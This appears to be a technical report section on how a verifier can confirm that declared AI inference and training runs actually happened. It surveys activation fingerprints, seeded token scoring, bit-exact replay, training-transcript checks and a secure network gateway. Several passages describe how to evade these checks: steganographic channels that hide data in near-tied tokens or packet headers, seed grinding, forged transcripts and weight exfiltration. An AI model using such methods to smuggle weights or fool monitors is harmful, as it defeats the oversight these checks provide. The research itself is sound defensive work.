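The verifier can feed the prompt and the operator's output through the model together in one prefill pass, which gives the model's prediction at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefill is 3–5 times as fast as decoding, which generates an answer token by token. If the verifier generated a fresh answer instead, one different token could change all the text after it. In the prefill pass, each prediction is based on the operator's own tokens, so the verifier can judge every position separately.

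### Why honest repeats differ

Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and computes a token's score from five terms: 10.0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If it starts with the large term, 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. The same happens with each of the other small terms, so the final score is 10.0. If the chip adds the small terms first, they come to 0.16, and 10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16, which rounds to 10.2. If another token scores 10.1, the order of addition determines which of the two scores higher.

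Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but a model adds up thousands of terms in every layer, and some tokens have nearly tied scores. GPUs also split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. The split depends on the GPU type, the software and the number of requests processed together. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times. Although the software always picked the highest-scoring token, the model produced 80 different texts.

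Most services also choose tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A verifier without the seed can check only whether the text is plausible for the declared model.

### Fingerprints of activations in INTELLECT-2

TOPLOC, a method from early 2025, compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally, instead of text. While generating an answer, the operator records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer and encodes them in a compact commitment. The verifier recomputes the activations in a prefill pass and accepts the output if they are close enough to the recorded ones.

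*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used TOPLOC in a reinforcement-learning run for a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors around the world generated the rollouts on their own machines, and trusted central machines computed the updates. A contributor could have saved money by running a smaller model, so each contributor's machine had to commit to its activations every 32 tokens. This slowed generation by about 1%, and checking was up to 100 times faster than generation. Contributors received rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones.

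A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model produces these activations when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A contributor could write an answer with a small model, run the large model over it in a single prefill pass, which takes little compute, and submit a matching fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added checks on the choice of tokens. The large model assigns very low probability to many of a small model's tokens, so an unusual number of low-probability tokens reveals the substitution. They also rejected answers that stopped at an improbable point, since stopping early saves compute, and assigned problems by a fixed formula so that contributors could not pick the easy ones.

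Researchers disagree about whether TOPLOC detects quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Jaghouar and colleagues say it does so reliably. Karvonen and colleagues say it fails because it applies one threshold to all models. When they trained classifiers on TOPLOC's measurements from honest and quantized runs, they detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from a few tokens, which suggests that the threshold is the problem and the fingerprint is sound.

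INTELLECT-2 was also an easier case than inspecting a suspected operator, because the people running the checks owned the model, assigned the prompts and supplied the software.

### Scoring tokens with a known seed

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to check the choice of tokens as well as the computation behind it. Much inference software picks a token by adding random noise to each candidate's raw score (its logit) and taking the highest total:

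total = logit + temperature × noise

The temperature sets how much the noise matters. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise, so only rounding can make an honest operator's choice differ. The DiFR score for a position is

score = total of the verifier's token − total of the operator's token

and both totals come from the verifier's own computation. The score is zero when the tokens match. If the verifier's token has a total of 14.20 and the operator's has 14.18, the score is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A score of 2.5 would be very hard to explain that way. The verifier reduces extreme scores to a fixed maximum, averages all the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

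In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. The score separated 4-bit quantization from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the two smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every deviation tested, including a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Small deviations take many tokens to detect because the altered model often still picks the same token over 95% of the time, and a matching token provides no evidence.

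Detection was harder with the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When Karvonen and colleagues counted several types of GPU and ways of splitting the model as honest, the average score no longer reliably distinguished honest outputs from those produced with the changed temperature or with a bug that occasionally chose randomly between the top two tokens. Detection recovered when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, or gave more weight to rare large scores. They also had to leave one honest software package out of the main comparison because its scores differed as much as those from a deliberately compressed KV cache. Someone has to decide which differences count as honest, and accepting larger differences lets a dishonest operator change more without being detected.

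None of these deviations involved a slightly fine-tuned copy of the declared model, which is the case that matters for the 95/5 argument. In that argument, a developer secretly updates a model on uninspected chips and uses inspected ones to generate rollouts. It's unclear how much the updated model could differ from the declared one before DiFR detected the change.

The seed makes the check much harder to fool. Without it, a verifier can measure how probable the tokens are on average, but Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the averages matched. DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the quantization. Customers can already use the method without a seed on open-weight models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise. But a dishonest provider could serve the declared model only when the temperature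 is zero.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed activations and doesn't need the seed. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints. Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating would be pointless because the operator would have to run the correct model to produce the fingerprints. That reasoning holds for a provider trying to save money, but an operator hiding a forbidden model might willingly run both models.

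### Reproducing every bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* distinguishes two causes of differing results. Most GPU programs add numbers in the same order whenever the conditions are the same, so their results can differ when the conditions change. A few let parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and nobody can repeat that order later. In tests of standard inference software, only certain programs that unpack weights stored as integers did this. Everything else was repeatable, without slower settings, once the following conditions were fixed.

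| What the verifier must know | Why it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Type of GPU | Its circuits add numbers in a fixed pattern and approximate some functions |
| Exact weights, in the number format used | A different format changes the rounding |
| How the model is split among chips | Partial sums combine in a different order |
| Software versions and any custom programs | They determine how the chip divides up long sums |
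| Batch size in every forward pass | The software may choose a different program for each size |

Different boards of the same GPU type gave identical results, as did the H100 and H200, which share a design. Results differed between GPU generations. The paper describes an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step, so a verifier would not need the operator's type of GPU.

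The emulator's results depended on the GPU and on which Nvidia software library did the matrix arithmetic. The emulator exactly matched an A100 and an L40S running the standard library at every length tested. It matched an H100 from 250 tokens upward, but at 100 tokens about 38% of the values in one step differed because the library had switched to a proprietary program. It matched an L40 only with a different library, CUTLASS. Most of these tests covered individual parts of a model with 4 billion parameters. The paper reports an exact match for the whole model only on the A100, with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

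Batch size is the most difficult condition to reproduce because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number changes as answers begin and end. The operator has to record the batch size for every forward pass. If a pass processes both new prompts and answers in progress, the operator also has to record the length of each request. These records take almost no storage, but an error in them would make an honest output fail an exact comparison. The content of the other requests doesn't affect the result, so a verifier could probably fill the rest of the batch with dummy text when rerunning the pass.

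However, a false batch size doesn't always show up in the output, so an operator could slip undeclared requests into a batch. Batches of four and five requests sometimes gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting prefill. Repeating the work on another generation of GPU also failed to reveal the batch size, because the hardware differences masked its effect. Operators can avoid the logging by using programs whose results don't depend on batch size. An early version of these reduced throughput by about 20%, though the Chinese company DeepSeek claims its own lose very little. But outputs from such programs don't reveal extra requests, so a verifier might prefer that operators not use them.

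Exact replay is also somewhat slower. Prefill and decoding round differently, so the verifier can't process a whole answer in one pass and expect identical bits. Emulating 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, for a model with 100 billion active parameters, would keep about 30 server processors busy for a day if emulation takes ten times the basic arithmetic. Under the same assumptions, the paper's most demanding case, with ten times as many requests and 100,000 tokens in each, would need about 4,600 processors, well above the "tens to hundreds" in the paper's main text.

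Exact replay could make tolerance-based checks unnecessary where an operator must log all these conditions and use software that gives repeatable results. A customer who knows little about a provider's servers still needs tolerance-based checks, as does a verifier who accepts several kinds of hardware. Even under strict inspection, DiFR would help when an exact match fails, because a small score would suggest a logging error and a large score would suggest a different model.

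### Hidden messages in ordinary answers

Any tolerance in the check leaves room for secret messages. When two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding could favor either, a dishonest operator can pick one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The answer still reads normally, but a partner who knows the scheme can recover the bits. An attacker could smuggle out a model's weights this way, and an operator could send data from an inspected site to a hidden one.

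Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much data an attacker who controls the server could hide in the choice of tokens. Their verifier estimates how likely each token is, given the seed and normal rounding noise, and flags any token below a threshold. If the threshold is 1/8, no more than eight tokens can pass at any position, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A choice among eight tokens carries three bits. In general, a threshold of 1/2^r limits the attacker to r bits per token. Without a check, one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 could carry about 17 bits. The attacker can usually send far less than the limit, because in most positions only one token is likely enough to pass.

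One paper reports that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden data could be limited to less than 0.5% of the information sent, slowing an attacker by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1 TB model from a server that sends out 1 TB a day would take over 200 days instead of one. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while its introduction gives 0.01%, a hundredfold difference that would matter a great deal at this volume. Later work reports a weaker bound under adversarial conditions.

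The slowdown protects large files much better than small ones. An attacker limited to 0.5% of 1 TB a day could still send out 5 GB daily. In Sheng and colleagues' math experiment, the last batch of rollouts captured most of what the training had achieved. By the earlier estimate, that batch would take up about 33 MB, which the attacker could send out in less than ten minutes.

The bound also assumes that the log is complete, that the attacker can't predict which entries the verifier will check, and that data can leave only as answers to logged prompts. It doesn't cover a model that reveals secrets as part of its normal behavior, because a faithful rerun would produce the same text.

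Exact replay would remove the choice between near-tied tokens, but an operator that picks the seeds could still hide a message in the outputs. It could try about 1,000 seeds for each answer to find an output whose hash starts with the ten bits it wants to send. Someone else should therefore choose the seeds, or the operator should have to commit to them before seeing the prompts.

### Testing without an end date

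A patient attacker can change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. If the verifier responds by testing every answer separately, it will eventually accuse an honest operator. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address both problems with a running measure of evidence. It starts at 1, and after each answer the verifier multiplies it by

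1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the verifier reacts. The verifier must set λ before seeing the answer.

With q = 0.1 and λ = 4, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 4.6 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.6. For an honest operator, the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 200 with an honest operator is at most 1 in 200, however long the verifier keeps watching. Four suspicious answers in a row would be enough to reach 200. The full method averages seven such measures, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch. After allowing for errors in q, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

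Mismatches are common even in honest runs. In the four models tested, only 0.4–1.75% of tokens differed, but 41–87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. The verifier therefore looks for mismatches between tokens that were not close to a tie.

This exposed every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could change tokens only at near-ties and did much better. The verifier always caught such an attacker on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but never within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030. No honest run set off the alarm. A simple rule, which raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues would class as dangerous, flagged nearly all honest runs, though their paper doesn't prescribe that rule.

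The 1,000 test runs for each setting came from resampling a limited set of recorded answers, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent runs would. The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and server software resemble those used to estimate q. An operator could invalidate the guarantee by changing its software, so the verifier would need to know about every update and recalibrate.

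### Proofs that don't repeat the computation

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it. Conventional proofs cover every step and take a long time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves most of that time by checking only a random part of the computation.

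The method starts with a public commitment to the correct model's weights. For each answer, the operator commits to all the activations computed along the way. The verifier then picks a random path from an output value back to the input. At each layer, the operator reveals the activation on the path, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The verifier checks that

activation = φ(sum of weight × previous activation)

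where φ is the function the model applies at that point. If the operator used another model, its activations shouldn't fit the committed weights.

Anchuri and colleagues compared their method with zkLLM, a conventional proof system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares both with re-execution.

| Method | Extra work for the operator | Work for the verifier | What a successful check supports |
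|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | About 1% of generation speed | One prefill pass | The declared model processed this text |
| DiFR with a shared seed | Almost none | One prefill pass | The declared model chose these tokens, within a tolerance |
| Exact replay | Logging, including batch sizes | Repeating or emulating each step | The declared setup gives exactly this result |
| Random paths | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, and a proof of about 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds | No substantially different model ran |
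| zkLLM | 388 seconds, and a proof of 183 KB | 2.4 seconds | Every step was correct |

A verifier that checks random paths needs neither a copy of the weights nor a powerful chip, although each proof reveals some weights and activations. The method gives much weaker assurance than a full proof. In the experiments, it distinguished a chat model from its base model, and three kinds of attempt to forge the activations failed. But instead of substituting another model, an operator could change a single value in a layer. If the layer has 4,096 values, one random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting the changed one. Catching the change with 96% probability would take about 13,000 paths, and at 3.4 MB each, the proofs would together be larger than the model. Anchuri and colleagues leave full security for language models as an open problem.

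For large-scale inspections, re-execution therefore seems better when the verifier can keep the weights on a trusted machine. Random paths suit a customer who can't run the model and mainly fears getting a cheaper one. Anchuri and colleagues also describe how to settle disputes between two servers when at least one is honest. A referee repeatedly narrows down where their computations diverge, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. That could help if an operator and a verifier each blamed the other's machine for a mismatch.

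### What a match leaves open

A match applies only to the outputs in the log. An operator could serve some users with a secret model and leave those answers out of the log, or run the declared model separately to produce matching records of outputs that no user received. Randomly sampling the log can't reveal missing answers, so an independent device would have to capture the traffic as it leaves the building. A match also doesn't show how the operator trained the model. Checking that would require re-executing parts of the training run.

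Checking the outputs also reveals little about what else the chips did. Exact replay may uncover undeclared requests in the same batch, but not a training job that ran before or after that batch. Suppose an operator declares that 1,000 chips each generated 700 tokens per second. If each chip can actually generate 1,400, then 500 chips could produce all the declared outputs, which would still match on replay, while the other 500 trained a different model.

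## Can a verifier check that a declared training run is the one that happened?

A verifier could check a declared training run by repeating short pieces of it. Repeating all of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 29,000 H100s another 100 days, and small rounding differences would grow until the two sets of weights no longer matched. To make the shorter checks possible, the operator keeps a training transcript: the code and settings, the random seeds, the data in the order the chips processed it, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way). In small experiments, checks of this kind caught most of the false transcripts that researchers tried. The checks are heuristics, and a determined operator may find a false transcript that the researchers didn't try and the checks don't catch.

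### Tying a transcript to the chips

A transcript could describe a run that never took place. Shavit proposed in 2023 to connect transcripts to what the chips actually held in memory:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the slice of the model's weights that it holds. The operator stores this snapshot. Its hash stays in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
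2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run and gives the verifier hashes of its contents.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. An operator who doesn't want inspectors in the building can ship the chips to a neutral site.
4. The operator names the transcript that each snapshot belongs to. On an isolated cluster that both sides trust, the verifier repeats the training that led up to the snapshot and compares the matching slice of weights.
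5. The verifier uses the same cluster to test whether the run followed the rules, for example on total computation or training data.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew the timing could load other weights just before each one. The operator must also supply transcripts for small runs, since a slice of weights doesn't show how large the whole run was.

The scheme's largest gap concerns chips that do other work, such as climate modeling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which chips were training and should therefore store snapshots. He would exempt some chips for now, so the guarantee would cover only chips the operator agrees to have monitored.

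### How many chips inspectors must examine

An inspection produces evidence if the chip took part in the run and stored a snapshot of it. The chance of this is

q = (chips in the run / all chips) × (1 − e^(−f × T))

where f is the number of snapshots per day and T the number of days between rounds of inspection. With f = 0.1 and monthly rounds, the second factor is 95%.

In one of Shavit's examples, an operator with 100,000 H100s secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at their peak rate. Each inspection has a 0.3% chance of finding evidence, so inspectors need 771 inspections over the year for a 90% chance of catching the run. Larger runs are much easier to catch. If 29,000 of the 100,000 chips take part, ten inspections have a 96% chance of finding a chip with a snapshot.

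The operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then visit more times during the run. Shavit found that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%. But snapshots from before the run crossed the legal threshold don't prove a violation, so the calculation guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. A verifier who wants to catch runs at 10^25 FLOP has to plan for a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

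Shavit estimated that catching training runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The estimate covers only the examination of chips and assumes that the verifier can recognize a false transcript afterward.

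### Repeating segments of a run

Shavit borrowed the method for checking transcripts from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a model, for instance after a theft. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which data it used in between. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps on the recorded data and accepts the segment if

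distance(repeated weights, recorded weights) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ must be larger than the differences that arise from repeating an honest run, but much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. To save work, the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that a forger's shortcuts would show up as unusually large changes.

Jia and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. Repeating an entire run gave weights that differed from the original by 95% of the distance between two independently trained models, while repeating a single step gave a difference of only 0.1% of that distance. Checking short segments therefore leaves plenty of room to set a tolerance for differences between honest repeats, and saving one checkpoint per pass through the data (every 390 steps) still worked.

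*Proof-of-Learning* also argued that forging a transcript would take at least as much computation as training, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) and other later work found ways to forge transcripts. One weakness is that the tolerance reduces the difference between two models to a single number, so several different checkpoints can fall within it, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. Different data can also produce almost identical updates. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses this to replace data in a log with data that the developer never used. A forger can also begin with weights that look random but lie close to the finished model, or design data that push the weights toward it.

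A state hiding a forbidden run would be a stronger opponent than the thief Jia and colleagues had in mind. It would have the true transcript to work from and, Shavit warns, might use more compute on the forgery than on the run itself. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic, because compute accounting could leave the operator too little undeclared compute for such a forgery.

### Testing what the model remembers

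Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper test that covers every segment. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. They measure this for a piece of text d as

memorization(d) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where the loss measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and the held-out text is similar material that the model never trained on. If the transcript is honest, memorization of each batch of data peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades.

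The test can also estimate how much of the declared data the operator skipped. The verifier calculates how much the model's memorization of each text rose during the segment and finds the level below which 10% of held-out texts fall. Few of the texts the model trained on should fall below that level, but about 10% of skipped texts should, because they behave like held-out ones. If 5% of all declared texts fall below it, the operator skipped at most about half of the declared data.

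Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, to prevent an operator from designing data to steer the weights. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order, so the operator has to choose the data before it can know what the weights will be when the model reaches any particular piece.

They tried several false declarations on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints.

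| False declaration | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The transcript joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model doesn't remember the earlier data |
| Some checkpoints are averages of two real ones | Memorization has no peak where it should |
| The operator claims data that the model never saw | Too many declared texts look like held-out ones |
| The operator leaves out data that the model did see | Only repeating the segment, which gives different weights |

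Adding undeclared data is the deception that matters most for a rule against training on dangerous data, and the memorization test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't have the hidden texts. Repeating a segment of the training revealed even an extra 5% of data when it was computer code, which differs from the declared web text, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. A large addition makes the weights change more than usual, which shows where to look, but an operator can hide this by skipping an equal amount of declared data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection, as would small amounts of data that insert a backdoor.

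The tests used 1% of the data and would take about 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting repeated segments. The memorization effect was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, which is encouraging for frontier models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the updates are smaller.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) also combines statistics with repeated segments. It compares statistics describing the gradients at each step with those from a reference run by the verifier. This exposed strong tampering with gradients, but an invented run that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than an honest one and was caught only by repeating segments. The method rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs, but it was tested on networks with only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Because of the reference run, verification also took 1.5–2.3 times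 as much computing as repeating the training, which would be infeasible for a frontier model.

### Copying the operator's rounding

A forger can exploit any tolerance for differences between the original run and a repeat. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for tolerance by making training on different types of GPU give exactly the same weights. The approach is "optimistic" because nobody checks a run unless a client suspects a problem. If one does, an auditor repeats the whole run, and the trainer and auditor each combine their checkpoint hashes into a single hash. If the two combined hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint that doesn't match. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints, and a judge then repeats only one short stretch of training.

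To get identical results, both sides calculate with more digits than they need and round after each layer. This removes most differences between GPUs, but not all. Suppose both round to whole numbers, and the operator's GPU gives 2.4999 where the auditor's gives 2.5001. The operator would round to 2 and the auditor to 3. The operator therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and rounds down too.

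The operator marks values that are already close to a rounded number so that the auditor does not copy its rounding decisions for them. If the operator has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of an image classifier and the fine-tuning of GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia GPU. The auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per step. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long for the operator and 1.3–1.7 times as long for the auditor. The GPT-2 log took about 18–20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the model at every step.

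The log would still be far too large for a frontier run. Each GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens, so the log grew by about 35 KB per token. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would produce about 530 petabytes (530,000 terabytes), and a larger model would add more per token. The higher precision would also slow training for developers who use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for speed. Srivastava and colleagues left training on many chips at once to future work.

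A verifier with the same type of GPU as the operator might not need the log. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated a run on one type of GPU with suitable settings. Three years earlier, Jia and colleagues had not managed this even with deterministic settings. Their repeated run produced a model more than half as far from the original as an independently trained model was.

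### Constraints against false transcripts

Baker and colleagues generalize these ideas. Their verifier reruns random segments of the training and also requires the whole transcript to meet constraints that a forger would find hard to satisfy together.

| Constraint | What it should rule out |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order come from a verifiable random seed | A starting point or data chosen to lead to a particular result |
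| The weights never jump, and the model remembers recent data | Joined runs and invented checkpoints |
| Activations and gradients match when the verifier repeats a segment | Checkpoints without a real computation between them |
| Values logged by chips or network taps match the transcript | A transcript of some other run |
| Values appeared in a known order or period | A transcript written afterward |
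| The model improves about as scaling laws predict | Implausibly fast or slow progress |
| Gradients differ from batch to batch | Data that always push the weights the same way |
| Changing the data, weights or code has the expected effect | Code that ignores its declared inputs |
| Compute accounting limits undeclared work | Forgeries that need a lot of computation |
| The code has the structure of gradient descent | Code that loads finished weights |

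Choi and colleagues' experiments support the checks on weight jumps and memorization, and show that memorization depends on the order of the data. They argue for random starting weights but did not test them against an attack. Baker and colleagues present the other constraints without testing them on false training transcripts, and say it is unclear which set of them would be enough. Some may be hard to apply. Scaling laws, for example, are imprecise and may not hold for unusual models.

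Random checks alone are unlikely to catch a joined run, in which an operator trains a model on forbidden data and then attaches an innocent beginning from another run. Both parts are genuine training, and only the segment at the join is false. A verifier who repeats 59 of 2,400 segments has about a 2.5% chance of choosing that segment. The test for joins therefore has to cover every segment, so it must use little compute on each one.

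An operator could also deceive a verifier who reruns the training code exactly, by hiding the finished weights in a file of "training data" and submitting code that copies them into the model instead of computing an update. Rerunning this code would give exactly the declared result. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues would require the code to have separate parts that compute the loss, compute the gradients and apply a simple update, for instance one that fits into 10,000 characters.

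The verifier could check the data by comparing word frequencies with those of ordinary text, tracing samples to public datasets, or using a trusted AI model to look for anything suspicious. Like Cankaya, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the evidence for later inspection with better methods.

### What checking a frontier run would cost

Suppose an operator declares a run of 10^26 FLOP in which 29,000 H100s trained a model with 400 billion parameters for 100 days. A checkpoint with full-precision weights and optimizer data needs about 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.8 TB. The verifier can repeat randomly chosen segments of the training between consecutive checkpoints. If at least 5% of the segments are false and every check is reliable, repeating 59 gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only 1% are false, the verifier has to repeat 299. These numbers don't depend on the length of the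 segments, so more frequent checkpoints reduce the computation by making each segment shorter, but they require more storage.

| Time between checkpoints | Storage | Share to repeat if 5% are false | Time for this on 1,000 H100s | Share to repeat if 1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 petabytes | 2.5% | 71 days | 12.5% |
| 10 minutes | 69 petabytes | 0.4% | 12 days | 2.1% |
| 1 minute | 690 petabytes | 0.04% | 29 hours | 0.2% |

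Shavit thinks operators would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. Checkpoints every ten minutes would keep the repeated computation below 1% in the 5% case, but memorization tests at 1.3% of the training computation would add about 38 days on the same 1,000 chips. The work would also be split differently across 1,000 chips than across the original 29,000, so the verifier would again need a tolerance.

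Nguyen and colleagues' system reduces the storage needed. The operator commits to a batch of checkpoints, the verifier immediately draws the segments it will repeat, and the operator deletes the rest. With daily draws and ten-minute segments, the operator in the example would hold at most about 1.3 petabytes instead of 69. Any test that covers every segment would have to run before the deletion. The verifier should not announce a fixed number of draws, because after the last one the operator would know that the verifier would not repeat any of the remaining segments.

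Choi and colleagues suggest another way for the verifier to save computation. It could have the operator repeat a suspicious segment on the operator's own chips, with more frequent checkpoints, and then check a small part of the repeated segment. This would also help a verifier who can't afford the operator's hardware.

### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues' method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during the run, so nobody can fix the data's order in advance. An operator could therefore choose rollouts that steer the weights toward a model it had trained in secret. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the operator didn't generate the data in a way that makes such a forgery possible, but don't work out how.

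A verifier could rerun a sample of rollouts with the weights that supposedly produced them, then repeat the update that followed. INTELLECT-2 already reran rollouts from contributors it didn't trust, but its own trusted machines computed the updates. The transcript would have to record which version of the weights generated each rollout, because many systems use slightly outdated weights, and an honest rollout could fail the check if the verifier reran it with the wrong version.

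Storing every version is less of a problem if only the changes are saved. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 1,000 full versions at 200 GB each would take up 200 TB. If only about 1% of the weights change visibly in each step, as in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, the changes would take up about 2 TB. The verifier would also need the optimizer data for any update it wanted to repeat, and would have to keep the repeated segments short so that small differences don't accumulate as they did in Sheng and colleagues' first attempt.

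## How could a verifier know that nothing undeclared ran?

Repeating parts of a training run can show that the run took place as declared, but it can't rule out other runs, because the operator chooses which ones to declare. Compute accounting is meant to leave too little unexplained chip time for a hidden job, but small errors in the assumed utilization can leave room for a large job. The verifier can also seal the site and record everything that enters and leaves. Hidden work could still run, but the operator would gain little from it unless the results got out, so the verifier mainly has to check whether declared work explains everything that left.

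Limiting hidden messages works best against undeclared work whose results take up a lot of space. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters fill 800 GB at two bytes each, while the answer to a yes-or-no question fits in one bit. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit would probably be futile. They aim to make the capacity for hidden messages too small for most useful results, and rely on other checks of the chips to catch hidden work that needs only very short messages.

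### A gateway that both sides can watch

Cankaya and colleagues designed a "Secure Gateway Device" for traffic between a data center and the outside world, which engineers call north-south traffic. Every cable to the outside has to pass through such a gateway, and the chips must have no other connection to the outside. In the main layout, the gateway sits just behind the point where the data center removes the encryption used on the internet, so it receives readable data. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the operator keeps the keys for later inspections.

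Data travels in packets, each with a payload, such as part of an answer, and headers that hold addresses and other technical numbers. Software can choose some of these numbers freely, so they can carry hidden messages. One example is the port number, which tells a computer which program a packet belongs to. A customer can send one bit per connection by connecting from either port 5000 or port 5001, which adds up to about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections per second. The gateway therefore acts as an active warden, a device that alters traffic to remove hidden messages. It overwrites the freely chosen fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

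Whoever chose the random numbers could hide messages in them. A fixed rule would prevent this, but it would also let attackers predict the numbers and hijack connections. The operator and the verifier therefore generate them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a number and commits to it with a hash, so neither can change its number after seeing the other's. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result is random if at least one side chose randomly. They do this in advance so that it doesn't delay packets.

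A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the payloads and sends the hashes to the verifier over an optical fiber. The operator may fear that this processor also leaks data, so a passive splitter, which can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, gives the operator a copy of everything on the fiber. The operator then recomputes the hashes from its own records to check them. The processor could still leak data through the timing or shape of the light pulses, so the hashes pass through a second device, controlled by the operator, that sends them on at regular intervals. Another splitter after this device lets the verifier check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes. Each side needs to trust only its own processors, and both can inspect the splitters, which contain no electronics.

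### Challenging a hash

Suppose the gateway computes one hash for every 150 packets. The site answers one prompt with 120 tokens and another with 70, sending each token in its own packet. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. The operator records which answers belong to which hash. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator has to submit both prompts and answers to a secure facility. There, trusted machines rerun the declared model, rebuild the 150 packets and check that their hash matches.

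Small groups of packets reduce the work per challenge but make the hashed content easier to guess. If a hash covered a single token and nothing unpredictable, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the right one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could recover a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or computing each hash over many packets.

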